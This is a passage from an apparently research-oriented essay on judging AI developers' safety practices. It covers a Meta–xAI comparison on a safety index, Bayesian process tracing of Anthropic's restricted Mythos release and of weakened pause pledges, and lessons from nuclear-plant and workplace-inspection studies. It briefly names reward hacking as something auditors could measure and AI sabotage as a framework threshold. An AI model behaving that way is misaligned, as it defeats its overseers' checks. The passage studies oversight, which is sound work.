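Lieberson's condition about measurement error deserves a closer look, because the reviewers, the evidence and the indicators all changed between the two editions.

The winter panel had eight members and the July panel seven. Six served on both, two left and one joined. As a rough calculation, suppose every reviewer graded every domain and all seven July reviewers gave xAI its July average of 0.65. If the six who stayed had given the same score in winter, the two who left would have needed to average 2.7, a B-minus, to produce xAI's winter score of 1.17. Such a large disagreement seems unlikely. On the same assumptions, the two who left would have needed to average 0.44 for Meta while the others gave 1.32. This smaller gap is easier to believe, so the change of reviewers could plausibly account for Meta's whole rise.

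Reviewers graded only the domains they knew, and the winter edition required just three grades per domain, so one person could have more influence than this calculation allows. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't do the obvious check of comparing grades from only the six reviewers who graded both times.

The six reviewers may also have become stricter. xAI's grade for its safety framework fell from D-plus to D, although eight of the nine material changes it made to the framework in December 2025 added or strengthened a commitment. The one change that weakened it could have outweighed the rest, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers expected more by 2026. If they became stricter with every company by the same amount, the effect cancels out when a researcher compares Meta's change with xAI's, as in any difference-in-differences, and can't explain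 why the gap between the two companies moved by 0.74 points.

Meta began answering the survey and xAI stopped, so reviewers had more to credit at Meta and less at xAI. Sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, which make up three of the four governance indicators, and answering the survey is itself an indicator of information sharing. None of the other six companies started or stopped answering. There are 56 ways to pick one of the eight companies as the new respondent and another as the dropout, and only two give a gap at least as large as 0.74, a p-value of 3.6%. But any other trait that changed only at these two companies would get the same p-value.

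The survey probably isn't the whole explanation. Z.ai answered it both times and still fell from D to F on governance. DeepSeek didn't answer it either time, and its combined loss on governance and information sharing equaled xAI's.

The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to Current Harms. Meta's grade there fell from D-plus to D-minus, so the new indicators can't explain Meta's rise and may have made it look smaller. xAI already had an F there. Benchmark results don't explain that grade, since xAI's Grok 4.3 tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four benchmark collections and beat it on the fourth, yet Google received a C. The reviewers' comments on xAI focus on sexualised images, including some of children. Meta's Muse Spark had no score on any of the four collections, so this domain can't show whether Meta's model behaves better than xAI's.

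Some of the evidence is also contradictory. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute praises Meta for bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors," but the grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security problems.

Meta's starting point may have been unusually low as well. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* links Meta's 29-point fall on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 to changes such as releasing no technical report for Llama 4. A company that documents one model very badly will probably do better with the next, even if nothing lasting has changed. Meta published a long safety report for Muse Spark, and its next few models will show whether it keeps doing so.

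### Adding the other seven companies

Adding more cases can reduce the number of explanations. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for this purpose in *The Comparative Method* (1987). QCA looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome, rather than assuming a single cause. The researcher codes each condition as present or absent, lists every possible combination in a "truth table," and notes which outcome the cases in each row had. The researcher then uses Boolean algebra to reduce the rows to the simplest rule that fits.

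The nine companies in July 2026 can be compared on five yes-or-no conditions: American ownership, a published framework, an answer to the survey, closed weights for the flagship model, and outside testing before release. These conditions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so with nine companies at least 23 must be unused. In fact 27 are unused, because some companies have the same combination.

| Companies | American | Framework | Survey | Closed weights | Outside testing | D+ or better |
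|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Z.ai | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | no | no | no | no | no | no |

"Outside testing" fits all nine companies, but so do "answers the survey and keeps its weights closed" and "answers the survey and is American." To choose between these rules, a researcher would need a company from one of the empty rows, such as an American one that answers the survey but doesn't use outside testers. The index has no such company, so the researcher has to assume what it would score, and that assumption determines which rule they choose.

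A perfect fit is also weak evidence with so few companies. If we replaced each company's five conditions with coin tosses, there would still be a 53% chance that no high-scoring company shared a row with a low-scoring one. QCA would then produce a rule that fits every company, even though the conditions were random. With two conditions there are only four rows, so a perfect fit by luck is much less likely. A researcher with nine companies should therefore pick one or two conditions in advance, based on a theory.

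### What defenders of small comparisons reply

The political scientists Dan Slater and Daniel Ziblatt defended paired comparisons in *The Enduring Indispensability of the Controlled Comparison* (2013), arguing that good ones never relied on Mill's logic alone. In good comparisons, researchers also choose cases that help rule out particular rival explanations and whose differences reflect those in the wider group. They state the proposed cause in terms general enough to apply elsewhere, and they look for evidence inside each case that it led to the outcome.

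This is a good answer to the charge that two cases can never support a causal claim, but Meta and xAI only partly meet the standard it sets. The pair rules out a few rival explanations but is less representative, since no other company in the index combines a dominant founder with a large social network. A cause such as "the company has no safety team with the authority to delay a release" could apply to other developers, unlike "Elon Musk lost interest in safety", but the public record on both companies is too thin to test it.

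John Gerring, another political scientist, accepts more of Lieberson's criticism. In *Case Study Research* (2007), he argues that case studies are generally better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. On this view, the comparison of Meta and xAI has been fairly productive. It suggests that companies may change their practices when they release a new flagship model, since Meta closed its weights, rewrote its framework and published its testing within one release cycle. A researcher could check that idea against release dates at other companies.

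Gerring also stresses change over time. In *An Experimental Template for Case Study Research* (2007), Gerring and Rose McDermott say the case study closest to an experiment is a pair in which one case undergoes a change and the other stays as it was. Having two editions of the index helps, because stable traits like nationality drop out when we compare changes between them. But xAI changed owners, lost co-founders and went through a scandal in the same months, so it is a poor stand-in for what Meta would have done without its own changes.

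Meta's internal records would help more than adding a third or fourth company to the comparison. If Meta hired Apollo Research and Irregular before anyone drafted the April framework, the framework can't be the reason for the tests. If the testing contracts cite a draft of the framework, or if staff objected to the cost until the new rules ended the dispute, the case that the framework led to the tests is much stronger.

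## Tracing single decisions inside a company

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. Researchers would use it to determine, for example, whether Meta hired outside testers before or after it drafted its new framework. The method doesn't require comparison with other companies, and one dated memo can sometimes show why a company withheld a model.

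### Four tests for a piece of evidence

A researcher lists the possible explanations for a decision and works out what evidence each would probably have left. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes four tests, which are easiest to see in a robbery investigation.

A robbery suspect's debts are a straw in the wind. They raise suspicion slightly, but many innocent people have debts. Whether the suspect was in town that day is a hoop test. Being abroad rules the suspect out, but being in town doesn't establish guilt. Stolen banknotes in the suspect's flat are a smoking gun. They are strong evidence of guilt, but failing to find them doesn't clear the suspect, who may have hidden the money elsewhere. A sharp video of the robber's face is doubly decisive, because it incriminates one person and clears everyone else.

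Political scientists have since put these tests into numbers, including Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs in *Mixing Methods* (2015) and Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022). They use Bayes' rule, which for two rival explanations is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one explanation seems relative to its rival before the researcher sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. With made-up probabilities, the four tests might look like this.

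| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

Real evidence can fall anywhere between these types. Its weight depends on how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the other, so a single document that fits only one explanation well can outweigh many that fit both.

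### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic says it instead gave access through its *Project Glasswing* programme to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

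Anthropic tested Mythos, found a danger and held the model back. It might have done so even without its safety framework, because of separate security worries, government pressure, a shortage of chips, or the publicity. The case therefore doesn't establish that the framework caused the restriction, though supporters of such frameworks might cite it as an example of one working.

The order of events narrows this down a little.

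| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework takes effect, and staff get an early version of Mythos |
| March | a data leak reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the restricted release |
| about 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |

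The February date for Mythos comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The leak and the stock market filing come from Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

If the framework forced the restriction, it must contain a rule that Mythos triggered. The explanation fails this hoop test. Version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in that version, and that the previous one had only listed them as a capability under assessment. After testing Mythos, Anthropic concluded overall that catastrophic risks, as the framework defines them, remained low.

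Anthropic also wrote, in a footnote to the system card, that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." This is close to a smoking gun against the framework explanation, because a company whose framework had just stopped a dangerous release would want people to know. Suppose the chance of such a footnote were 2% if the framework had required the restriction and 30% if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 15, and a researcher who started at even odds would give the framework explanation about a 6% chance.

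The framework may still have mattered indirectly, by helping Anthropic build up the staff and habits that led it to test for hacking at all. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the framework, believes the earlier versions made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thinks they did this partly by pushing researchers to develop better classifiers, but largely by getting many departments to work towards the same goal. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, so the framework may have done more to end the restriction than to cause it.

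### Security, government, chips and publicity

Anthropic says it based the decision on its testers' finding that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. If so, the finding must have come before the decision. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when*, argues that the launch partners had the model well before 7 April, partly because the announcement already included their testimonials. The decision therefore probably came during the six weeks after staff got the model. Anthropic's account of the release decision gives no date for it or for the hacking tests.

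A letter asking Anthropic to hold Mythos back would be smoking-gun evidence of government pressure, much like the order that suspended Fable 5 in June. Anthropic gave the model to government organisations for testing, but its account of the decision mentions no such request. The lack of a letter is only weak evidence against pressure, since officials can ask in private. But a company might disclose such a request, as OpenAI did in June when it said the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6, so the lack of one is still some evidence.

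The prices fit a shortage of chips. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. According to Nolan, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, twice the price of Anthropic's next most advanced model, Opus 4.8. The preview therefore cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, and the price fell by 60% in two months. This pattern might well appear if the model was too expensive to run for everyone in April, but it might also appear if the preview was a small programme for large companies, where Anthropic had little reason to set a low price.

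Other evidence counts against the chip explanation. Anthropic's terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work, but a company short of chips would care how much they used the model, not what they used it for. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, or 800 billion output tokens at the preview price, though that may be a small part of its capacity. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so the cost of running them can't explain why the public got only the version with the extra safeguards.

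The remaining explanation is publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing, and notes that a public version followed only two months after Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release. The stock market filing came about a week before that release. But building safeguards could also have taken two months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, which meant some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8 instead. By Anthropic's early figures, this affected at most 5% of sessions. Its willingness to annoy customers is better evidence of real concern than a press release, although 5% is a fairly small sacrifice.

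### An update with made-up numbers

Suppose there are two possible explanations for why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The first is that security was decisive, so Anthropic would have released the model to the public if its hacking results had been unremarkable. The second is that Anthropic would have restricted it anyway, because of limited chips or for publicity. A researcher starts by treating the two as equally likely. The probabilities below are illustrative.

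| Evidence | Chance if security was decisive | Chance if restricted anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability that security was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives security as the reason | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| The price is high, then falls by 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 43% |
| Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 60% |
| In June the public gets only the version with extra safeguards, at the same price | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | 81% |

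Anthropic's stated reason raises the probability only from 50% to 53%, because the company would probably have given the same reason under either explanation. This requires no dishonesty, since Anthropic could have sincerely worried about attacks, also lacked the chips for a public release, and naturally talked about the attacks. The statement would double the odds only if a company with other decisive reasons kept quiet about security more than half the time, which seems unlikely when citing security makes it look responsible.

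The footnote about the framework came from the same company and document, yet with these numbers it shifts the odds by a factor of 15. Both statements may be equally honest, but the footnote is more informative because Anthropic would have been unlikely to write it if the framework had forced the decision.

Anthropic's internal records could probably settle the question. If they included a plan to release Mythos to the public in April, with the chips already reserved, and an email cancelling it the day after the hacking results came in, that would be doubly decisive evidence, confirming the security explanation and ruling out the capacity one. A capacity forecast from early February that already limited Mythos to 50 customers would be almost as strong evidence that capacity was the reason.

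### Four companies loosen their promises to pause

The second decision involves several companies. Early safety frameworks implied that a developer would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traced how the companies made their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

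| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: may loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" | October 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones; February 2026: drops the pause pledge |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no mention of rivals' models | February 2025: following its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
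| Meta | no published framework | February 2025: the highest risk level applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat; April 2026: may release "high" risk models with safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no mention of rivals' models | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacks comparable ones |

At least four explanations are plausible, and each would have left different traces.

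| Main reason | Expected timing | Expected wording | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | after rivals catch up or loosen their own rules | pledges depend on rivals | the companies under most pressure first, then the others |
| Thresholds that nobody could test | after a company fails to establish whether a model has crossed one | general arguments replace specific tests | the companies with the most capable models first |
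| Laws that made promises enforceable | around the time a law passes or takes effect | firm promises become goals or move to other documents | only companies the law covers, at about the same time |
| Changed federal policy | after January 2025 | pledges depend on government action | American companies together |

The dates rule out the 2024 presidential election and California's SB 53 as the origin of the trend. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, before the election and almost a year before SB 53 passed. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also published their clauses before the law passed. The law could still have influenced later changes, and companies may have expected a similar law.

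The changes in early 2025 are harder to interpret. On 20 January President Trump took office and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American models. A company that loosened its pledge in the following weeks could have been responding to either event. Google DeepMind and Meta also faced the February deadline from the Seoul summit, so they would probably have published something that month anyway.

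The wording supports competition as the explanation, because all four companies introduced some comparison with other models or developers. A company that merely found its thresholds impossible to test would not need to mention rivals. But the idea predates the race of 2025. Karnofsky worked with METR on its original proposal in 2023, which already suggested that a company might continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead. Some companies may have copied that exception.

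In September 2025, the month California passed SB 53, Google DeepMind removed its general exception concerning other organisations but kept a narrower clause about security. If fear of enforcement had been driving the company's revisions, it would probably have kept the general exception.

### The reasons the companies gave

Anthropic has given the longest explanation. In version 3.0 it describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

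Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to prove that a model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous, and pausing in that position would look like raising a false alarm.

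By this account, the old rules also distorted the company's judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a damaging pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His admission that the pressure existed is more informative than the usual corporate explanation, because a company that only wanted to justify a popular decision would probably leave it out.

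OpenAI gives a narrower reason, which is that its safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk if a rival has already released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promises to lower its safeguards only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues found no similarly detailed justification from Google DeepMind or Meta.

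Competition and untestable thresholds together best explain why Anthropic didn't keep its pledge. Uncertainty about thresholds explains why it stopped committing to specific tests, but a company unsure whether its model is dangerous could pause until it knows. Anthropic's reason for not pausing is that its rivals wouldn't wait. The Bayesian calculation needs explanations that can't both be true, so a researcher would have to compare "competition alone", "thresholds alone" and "both together", or ask whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge if one of the two conditions had been absent.

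### Why February 2026

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 passed, which is fairly strong evidence that the idea didn't come from the law. He also denies that a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted the change, describing that loss of hope as old news. But a new US president had taken office the month before he began pushing, so federal policy may have influenced the proposal even if it didn't trigger the final decision.

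A proposal from February 2025 doesn't show why Anthropic adopted the policy a year later. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. These people may have had different reasons from the person who drafted the text.

SB 53 is a plausible reason for the timing, because version 3.0 took effect less than eight weeks after the law did. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to pause had become riskier to make. Zhu found that Anthropic had kept a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and in version 3.0 the company says it will handle legal duties in separate documents. This separation could count for or against SB 53 as the reason. Anthropic may have created the compliance framework so that its voluntary promises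 would no longer be enforceable. Or, once that framework existed, the law may have given Anthropic less reason to change its voluntary promises.

The drafts would show which explanation is more likely. If versions from summer 2025 still contained the pause pledge, and it disappeared after a lawyer's memo about SB 53, the law was probably decisive. If the pledge was already missing in spring 2025, the law can at most have affected the timing. For the threshold explanation, the useful records are test reports and any messages in which staff discuss how a positive finding would hurt the company. For the competition explanation, they are board papers estimating how far the company would fall behind if it paused, and notes from the other three companies showing whether their drafters were responding to Anthropic's text.

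Outsiders rarely see a company's internal documents, but some public ones are more reliable than a blog post. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for false statements in its prospectus, so a prospectus that described a pause pledge as a legal or commercial risk would be stronger evidence of the company's reasons than an explanation on its website.

### How a researcher can go wrong

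Once the outcome is known, the steps towards it tend to look inevitable. The best protection is to write down what each explanation implies before looking at the evidence. Anthropic made this partly possible for Mythos by writing in April that it was developing safeguards to release with its next general-access models. In June it released Fable 5 with those safeguards. A researcher who had recorded in April what a chip shortage would look like by summer could have compared the explanations more fairly than one who started in December.

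Choosing the evidence afterwards is just as risky. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos, which suggests another explanation, that the company changed its rules because a model was about to trigger them. The new version also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Mythos didn't cross the remaining threshold, but was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model.

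The coincidence is worth investigating but weaker than it looks. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A model released on a random day in that period would be about nine days from the nearest new version of the policy on average. Someone looking for a suspicious date would probably have found one, and a gap of two days would have seemed almost as striking as no gap at all.

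Another complaint is that the likelihoods are subjective, and informed observers do disagree about the same facts. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, took the security reason seriously, while Stratechery sympathised with the cynics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, commenters disagreed about the footnote. One reading is that the framework had failed to stop a dangerous model, and another is that Mythos posed a specific threat outside the framework's purpose. On both readings, the framework didn't require the restriction, so the disagreement doesn't affect that conclusion.

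A researcher can deal with the rest by trying a range of numbers. If the footnote's likelihood ratio were only 1 to 3, the framework explanation would have a 25% chance instead of 6%, but it would still be the less likely one. The stated reason remains weak evidence under any numbers chosen on the assumption that companies like to look responsible.

Dependence between pieces of evidence is a bigger problem. The calculation for Mythos multiplied four likelihood ratios as if the pieces of evidence were independent. But a company that had publicly given security as its reason would want its later actions to match, even if its real reason was a shortage of chips. Suppose a company short of chips that had made this statement would limit partners to cybersecurity work 60% of the time instead of 40%, and keep the unrestricted version from the public 50% of the time instead of 25%. The last two likelihood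 ratios then fall from 2.0 and 2.8 to 1.3 and 1.4, and the probability that security was decisive falls from 81% to 58%, barely above the starting probability.

This is probably the fairer figure, because nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Ten statements by its executives could amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Partners' contracts, chip suppliers' records or government emails would add more, since Anthropic didn't write them to support its announcement.

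### Reasons for a practice and its effect on risk

Knowing exactly why Anthropic restricted Mythos wouldn't show that the restriction made anyone safer. That depends on whether the partners fixed flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many were fixed or how many attacks were prevented.

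A researcher could better estimate the effect of restricting Mythos by taking the flaws that partners fixed and testing whether public models, including those released later, can find them in the unfixed code. If no public model could find a flaw until after partners had fixed it, the head start may have helped. If models already on sale in April could find it, restricting Mythos made less difference, though partners might not have looked for the flaw without the programme.

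A company's reasons for dropping a pause pledge are also weak evidence about the effect of dropping it. Karnofsky doesn't expect any frontier company to pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, dropping the pledge didn't prevent a pause. Williams and Freund were less worried than some other critics, partly for the same reason. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge would have attracted scrutiny.

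OpenAI argues that lowering its safeguards needn't add much risk once a rival has done so, which is also partly a claim about effects. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops the same safeguard exposes its own customers as well. Companies may also misjudge how well a rival's safeguards work, and one company's decision to lower its safeguards could lead several others to follow.

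Process tracing can help answer part of the question about effects. Karnofsky describes how the old framework led to better protection against jailbreaks: it made robustness an official goal, researchers prioritized classifiers, and one officer coordinated the many departments that had to install and maintain them. Each step should have left dated records, so an auditor with access could check whether the framework caused the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. To find out how much misuse the classifiers prevent, Anthropic would need different evidence, such as an experiment comparing its models with and without them.

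## Nuclear plants and randomly chosen workplaces

Older industries have produced better evidence on safety than AI has, partly because they have more sites to compare. Two of the clearest examples come from American nuclear reactors that changed owners and Californian workplaces that the state picked at random for inspection.

### New owners for 48 reactors

For four decades, price-regulated utilities owned every US power reactor. In the late 1990s many states began opening their electricity markets to competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that almost half of the country's 103 reactors then went to independent producers. Davis and Wolfram's working paper, quoted in the Virginia blog post *Should Dominion Virginia Power Spin Off its Nukes?*, gives the number as 48. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise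 profits.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this fear with difference-in-differences, using the unsold reactors to estimate how safety would have changed at the sold ones if they had not been sold. In Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics (2014), the outcomes are unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are fairly infrequent, but the results held up in several versions of the analysis.

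A rough calculation shows why the estimates are noisy. Suppose each reactor has 0.7 unplanned shutdowns a year, and a researcher has ten years of data from before the sales and ten from after. The 48 sold reactors would have about 336 shutdowns in each decade, and the other 55 about 385. Even with this many shutdowns, the sales would have to cut them by roughly a quarter for the study to have 80% power.

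The finding that the sales made reactors safer has also proved fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). Neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai report that the sales made reactors less safe.

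The 48 reactors also provide less information than 48 independent observations would. The industry consolidated during the same period, and by 2012 three companies controlled a third of US nuclear capacity. Reactors with the same owner probably resemble each other, which is the clustering problem again. Consolidation also makes it hard to separate the effect of competition from that of joining a larger company with more experience.

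Meltdowns were too rare to study. Hausman notes that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly and assumes that it rises and falls with the smaller events. If the 48 sold reactors ran for ten years, that would be 480 reactor-years. Even if the true rate were one meltdown per 160 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Across 103 reactors, that rate would mean a meltdown about every year and a half, so ten years without one at the sold reactors would rule out only implausibly high risks.

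AI researchers face the same gap between the incidents they can count and the disasters they worry about. Incident counts are probably a weaker guide to the risk of disaster in AI, since the results of different safety tests barely agree on which OpenAI model is safest.

Hausman's explanation for the improvement may not carry over to AI either. In a competitive market, a reactor's owner earns large profits while the reactor runs and loses them when it shuts down, which is a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. An AI developer doesn't automatically lose revenue when its model helps someone commit a crime.

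### A lottery for inspections

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, came closer to running an experiment. From 1996 to 2006, it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't selected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

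In testimony to Congress under the same title (2012), Levine explained that choosing workplaces by lottery removes two sources of bias. Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not anyone visits, which makes inspections look effective.

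Levine and colleagues measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs employers keep for the safety agency, because inspections don't change anyone's incentive to file claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order improvements, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while the number of real ones falls. After regulators fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

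Levine also warned Congress about a federal programme that recognises employers for good safety practices. Its members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but an employer needs a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 firms with average rates adopt the recommended practices, and the practices do nothing. Two years later some firms will have improved by luck, and only those can join. It will look as if the programme made its members safer. A safety certificate for AI developers would be misleading in the same way if only companies with good recent records could get one.

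Even the Californian study was an imperfect experiment, because Levine and colleagues didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw. They had to build the comparison group themselves by matching on industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason. Some of the comparison firms may have been drawn but never inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. A regulator could easily avoid this problem by keeping a list of every entrant in the draw.

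The federal safety agency, OSHA, ran a larger lottery because it couldn't afford to inspect every hazardous workplace, according to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, among 13,251 workplaces in the draws from 2001 to 2010, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years (p = 0.07).

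That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80% of the selected workplaces received one and 24% of the others received one within three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-point difference gives a little over 5%, though the correction is rough because many of the inspections in the other group came later. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

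### How AI developers compare

Both lines of research needed many sites, a change that didn't depend on how safe each site was, and outcomes recorded the same way at every site. AI developers fall short on all three, to different degrees.

The number of sites is the most obvious difference. Lei and Tsai could overturn a finding from 103 reactors by dropping two years of data, and the effect of federal inspections fell just short of statistical significance even with 13,251 workplaces. A regulator with nine companies can't expect to detect effects of 3% or 9% by comparing one company with another.

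Changes made for reasons unrelated to safety are also rare in AI. The reactor sales followed from state decisions about electricity markets, although a researcher would still want to check whether utilities sold their most troubled plants. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is perhaps the closest parallel, since nobody seems to have arranged it to change xAI's safety practices. But it is only one sale, and many other things changed at xAI in the same months.

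A regulator could improve the outcome data fairly easily, and France's nuclear industry shows what problems to avoid. *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) studies more than 19,000 safety events that the operator of France's 58 reactors had declared since 1973. Declared events rose over the years, while automatic shutdowns steadily fell. Part of the rise came from stricter reporting rules, and a plant may also declare more events because its managers are more open. The paper therefore relies on events that a plant can't hide, such as automatic shutdowns, and on the years from 1997 to 2015, when the rules for declaring those events stayed the same.

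In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, the same team (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) studied local commissions that monitor French plants and inform residents. An extra €2,000 in a commission's annual budget led to about 1% more reported events, but the researchers found no significant improvement in safety. Anyone who judged the commissions by the number of reported events would have concluded that they made the plants more dangerous.

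AI has few events that a company can't hide. Customers notice when a developer withdraws a model or reverts it to an earlier version, but they rarely learn why. Outside tests like Gray Swan's are a better substitute for workers' compensation claims, because the same people apply the same test to every model whether or not its developer keeps good records.

### What could stand in for a plant

Since nobody can create more frontier developers, a researcher might look for smaller units inside each company that an auditor could examine separately.

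| Unit | What an auditor could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | resistance to misuse, reward hacking, accuracy of the safety report | developers carry fixes over to the next model |
| Product, such as a chatbot or coding tool | safeguards, monitoring, response to reported incidents | several products often run on one model |
| Team | whether staff follow testing and approval rules | staff talk to each other and change teams |
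| Data centre | physical security, control over who can copy model weights | may belong to a cloud provider; covers only theft and tampering |

A data centre looks most like a nuclear plant, but most of the harms people worry about don't depend on where a model runs. Products are probably the best choice for a study of audits. A company can have several at once, each with its own users and settings, and auditors can test them all in the same month. Model releases are more important, but a company makes only a few major ones a year.

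None of these units helps with a practice that covers the whole company. Audits are more promising because an auditor can examine one product closely and leave another until later.

### What a regulator or auditor could arrange

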